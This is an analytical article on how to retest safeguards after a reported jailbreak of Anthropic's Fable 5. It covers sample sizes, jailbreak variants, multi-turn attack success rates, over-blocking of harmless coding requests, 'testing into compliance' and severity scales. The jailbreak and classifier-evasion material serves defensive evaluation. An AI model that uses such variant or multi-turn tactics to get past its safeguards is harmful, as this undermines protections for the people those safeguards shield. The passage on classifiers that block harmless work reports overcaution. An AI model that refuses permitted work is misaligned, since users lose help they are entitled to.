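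The comparison is much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because it covered only the tasks Amazon's researchers had tried. To find the technique's limits, an evaluator would have to use it on Fable 5 with tasks the weaker models can't do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but gives no details of such a test.

How often each model succeeded also matters. Suppose Fable 5 finds a vulnerability in 95% of attempts and an older model finds it in 5%. Both "could" find it, but an attacker using the older model would need about 20 attempts on average and would have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts for any of the models.

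The comparison can't show whether the fix works either. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the user may still get the answer unless Opus 4.8 refuses. A retest should record the reply the user finally receives as well as whether the classifier blocked the request.

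Most of the technical claims in this case come from Anthropic. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, which is valuable because they don't work for the company. But their verdict that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" comes to us through Anthropic, which gives no figures from their tests.

### How many attempts support "over 99% blocked"?

If an evaluator tries the reported technique 200 times against the new classifier and one attempt gets through, the classifier has blocked 99.5% of attempts. But at 95% confidence, the true share that gets through could still be more than 2%, so a claim that the classifier blocks "over 99%" needs a larger sample.

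The evaluator wants to rule out a success rate of 1% or more for the technique. If *c* of *n* independent attempts succeed, the sample is large enough when a true rate of 1% would produce *c* or fewer successes at most 5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(*n* − *k*) ≤ 0.05,

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *c*. With no successes this reduces to 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives 299 attempts. With one success the evaluator needs 473, and with two, 628.

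The smallest sample is often a poor choice because even a good fix can easily fail the test. The table shows how likely a fix is to pass each test.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Passes if 0.5% get through | Passes if 0.1% get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |

A classifier that lets through one attempt in 200 blocks over 99% of attempts, but it would probably fail all three tests. A developer that expects to be that close to the limit should plan a test with thousands of attempts.

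The evaluator has to choose one row before starting, or use one of the sequential tests described earlier. If a fix still lets through exactly 1% of attempts, an evaluator who starts with 299 attempts, then extends to 473 after one success and to 628 after two, would accept it about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

The attempts also have to represent the technique, so the evaluator should apply it to 299 different held-out requests rather than send one prompt 299 times. For Fable 5, the requests could involve different codebases and kinds of vulnerability.

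Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts its figure is based on, how much they varied or whether any had been used to train the classifier. The figure could be accurate, and Anthropic has the resources to run enough tests, but readers can't calculate how uncertain it is. Anthropic did give a sample size for an earlier defence, Constitutional Classifiers. Kumari reports that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 jailbreak prompts. If those prompts were independent, the margin of error on the 4.4% would be about 0.4 percentage points.

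### Blocking the technique but not its variants

A developer can block the reported version of a technique almost completely while small variations still work, so a retest needs separate results for the reported version and the variations.

Suppose the evaluator makes 900 attempts with the reported technique, all of which fail, and 100 with variants of it, 9 of which succeed. The developer could truthfully report that the fix blocked 99.1% of attempts, even though the variants, which an attacker would try next, succeed 9% of the time.

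*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no developer can prevent every jailbreak and measures how well a defence can adapt after seeing only a few. Its methods use a language model to generate many variants of each observed jailbreak, then use these to build the defence. The most effective method trained a classifier to block such prompts. After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, it reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 on attacks that differed from them.

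The 240-fold reduction for the reported technique and the 15-fold reduction for its variants are both large, but they could lead to different decisions. If the technique and its variants both originally worked 48% of the time, their success rates would fall to 0.2% and 3.2%, so the fix would meet a 1% limit only for the reported technique.

Developers have since put similar ideas into use. Constitutional Classifiers screen both prompts and responses, so they can stop a harmful answer even if the prompt looks unfamiliar. OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt a response. Anthropic trained Fable 5's new classifier within about two weeks of the order, starting from a single report. The figure Anthropic published covers "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", and it gives no figure for variants of that technique.

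The variants should include conversations with several turns, because a good result on single prompts is poor evidence of how a model will do in longer conversations, and vice versa. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded at rates in the low single digits with single prompts, but between 11% and 16% of the time in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Amazon's Nova models did better in the longer conversations than on single prompts.

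A model's settings can affect retest results as much as the prompts do. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its failure rate in multi-turn attacks by more than 40 percentage points. A developer that retested only with reasoning on could approve a fix that works badly for users who leave it off.

Fable 5's fix is also part of the deployment and requires no change to the model's weights. Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and planned to restore it next on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The evaluator should run at least a small sample of prompts on each platform, including some of the original ones, to check that the fix is switched on.

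### Testing harmless requests too

A classifier that blocks every request would pass any jailbreak test, so a retest must also measure how often the fix blocks harmless requests.

Anthropic acknowledges that the fix, a new classifier for Fable 5, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The company had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and users had complained about this before the order.

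Suppose the old classifier blocked 2% of harmless coding requests and the new one blocks 3%. On a service that receives a million such requests a day, the new classifier would block 10,000 more of them daily. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator would need about 3,800 requests for each classifier if the two samples were separate. If the evaluator ran the same saved requests through both, about 800 would be enough, provided the new classifier blocks everything the old one did.

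The harmless requests should include some that resemble the jailbreak as well as some from ordinary use. For Fable 5, the first kind would come from people who ask a model to review their own code for mistakes. These users are the most likely to be worse off after the fix, and a random sample of all requests might contain very few of theirs.

### Retesting until the model passes

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and the evaluator accepts it if it passes 20 independent runs. It will pass with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the developer can repeat the whole test twice after a failure, the chance of passing at least once is

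1 − (1 − 0.358)³ ≈ 74%.

The model is no safer on the third try than on the first. If the evaluator counted all 60 runs together and still required no failures, the chance of passing would be less than 5%.

Developers can also make this mistake by testing new versions until one passes. A team might train ten versions of a classifier, test each with the same 20 runs and release one that blocks every attempt. If all ten versions let through 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. The team would have made a real change each time and might believe that the last one worked.

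As with choosing the strongest attack, the team should test the chosen version of the fix once, on held-out prompts. If it fails, the team should test the next version on new held-out prompts, and the developer should report how many versions came before it.

### How drug regulators handle retests

Drug manufacturers have a similar incentive to repeat a test, because a failing result can mean throwing away a whole batch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how they should respond to such a result in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, which it revised in 2022.

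The manufacturer first looks for a laboratory error, such as a badly calibrated instrument. If it finds one, a retest can replace the original result. If it doesn't, the failing result stays on record and counts towards the decision about the batch, even if later tests pass. The manufacturer must set the maximum number of retests beforehand, and a second analyst should do them. The FDA calls repeated testing in search of a pass "testing into compliance" and regards it as unscientific.

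An evaluator can adopt most of this directly. The equivalent of a laboratory error might be a request that went to the wrong version of the model, or a judge that marked a refusal as a harmful answer. A refusal on a second try doesn't show an error in the first test, because models vary from run to run. For the same reason, one failure need not mean rejection, since a model can meet a 1% limit and still fail occasionally. The evaluator should count every valid run and compare the overall failure rate with the limit.

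Under federal regulation 21 CFR 211.192, a drug manufacturer must investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failure to meet a specification, whether or not it has already distributed the batch. The investigation must extend to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs, that may be connected to the failure. The manufacturer must also record its conclusions and follow-up in writing.

In the example of 40 variants, a similar rule would require the flagship's developer to investigate its other 3 variants even if nobody had reported a problem with them. It would also cover a separately trained model that used the same refusal examples or the same filter, because that model might share the cause of the problem. The comparison works less well for the 36 variants that other people made, because the developer can't recall them as a drug company recalls its own batches.

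### How severity should set the limit

A 1% limit on the success rate in a retest is sensible for a jailbreak that makes a model swear, but far too loose for one that produces working attacks on a power grid.

Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It sums scores for how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix or becomes worse in combination with another.

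The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 version is very similar. It scores four comparable factors from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Anthropic intends each level of its scale to be several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator can set limits that keep the expected harm per attempt constant, so a jailbreak five times as serious as another should have an acceptable success rate a fifth as high. The table assumes a factor of five between levels and a limit of 5% for a low-severity jailbreak. Both numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic's draft doesn't set acceptable rates.

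| Severity | Highest acceptable success rate | Attempts needed with no success |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 5% | 59 |
| Medium (2) | 1% | 299 |
| High (3) | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Critical (4) | 0.04% | 7,488 |

The limits should be lower still if attackers can retry easily. To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.05% or less. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 5,800 attempts with no success.

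A developer may be unable to run thousands of varied tests in the first few days after a serious report. It can restrict access in the meantime, as the government did when it allowed Mythos 5 back only for approved organisations. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

Both scales depend heavily on how a jailbreak compares with other tools. Anthropic's scale gives an overall score of 0 to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe just before then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

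By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would also score 0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. The comparison may well be right, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the incident, and the score would depend on Anthropic's own unpublished tests. An outside evaluator should repeat the comparison and try the technique on harder tasks before using the score to justify a small retest. A score based only on the tasks in the original report could be too low.

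The same jailbreak can have different scores on different members of a model family. One that unlocks only routine work on one model may unlock something new on a more capable successor. A developer that leaves a low-scoring jailbreak unfixed should therefore test it again on each stronger model.

### Does anyone have to retest related models?

Anthropic's draft scale has no rule about which other models a developer must test after a jailbreak. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari describes such a rule in the Forum's framework. Both scales are for grading a reported jailbreak. A high grade could prompt a wider search, but the developer would decide how wide.

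Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to update their report on a model when they have reason to think that its risks may no longer be acceptable. The Code's examples include serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, so an incident with one model can oblige a developer to reassess a related model. But the Code doesn't specify which related models to retest after a jailbreak, or how many tests to run on each.

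When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. According to Lutnick's letter, the company also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Those protocols could require trying known jailbreaks on each new release, but neither side has published them.

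The June order restricted Mythos 5 over a jailbreak reported in a related model, Fable 5. Retesting Mythos 5 for the same bypass would have revealed little, because it has fewer safeguards to bypass. Testing other models behind the same kind of classifier would have been more useful. Anthropic tested whether several of its older models could do the same tasks, but it has not said whether the technique also got past the safeguards on any of them.
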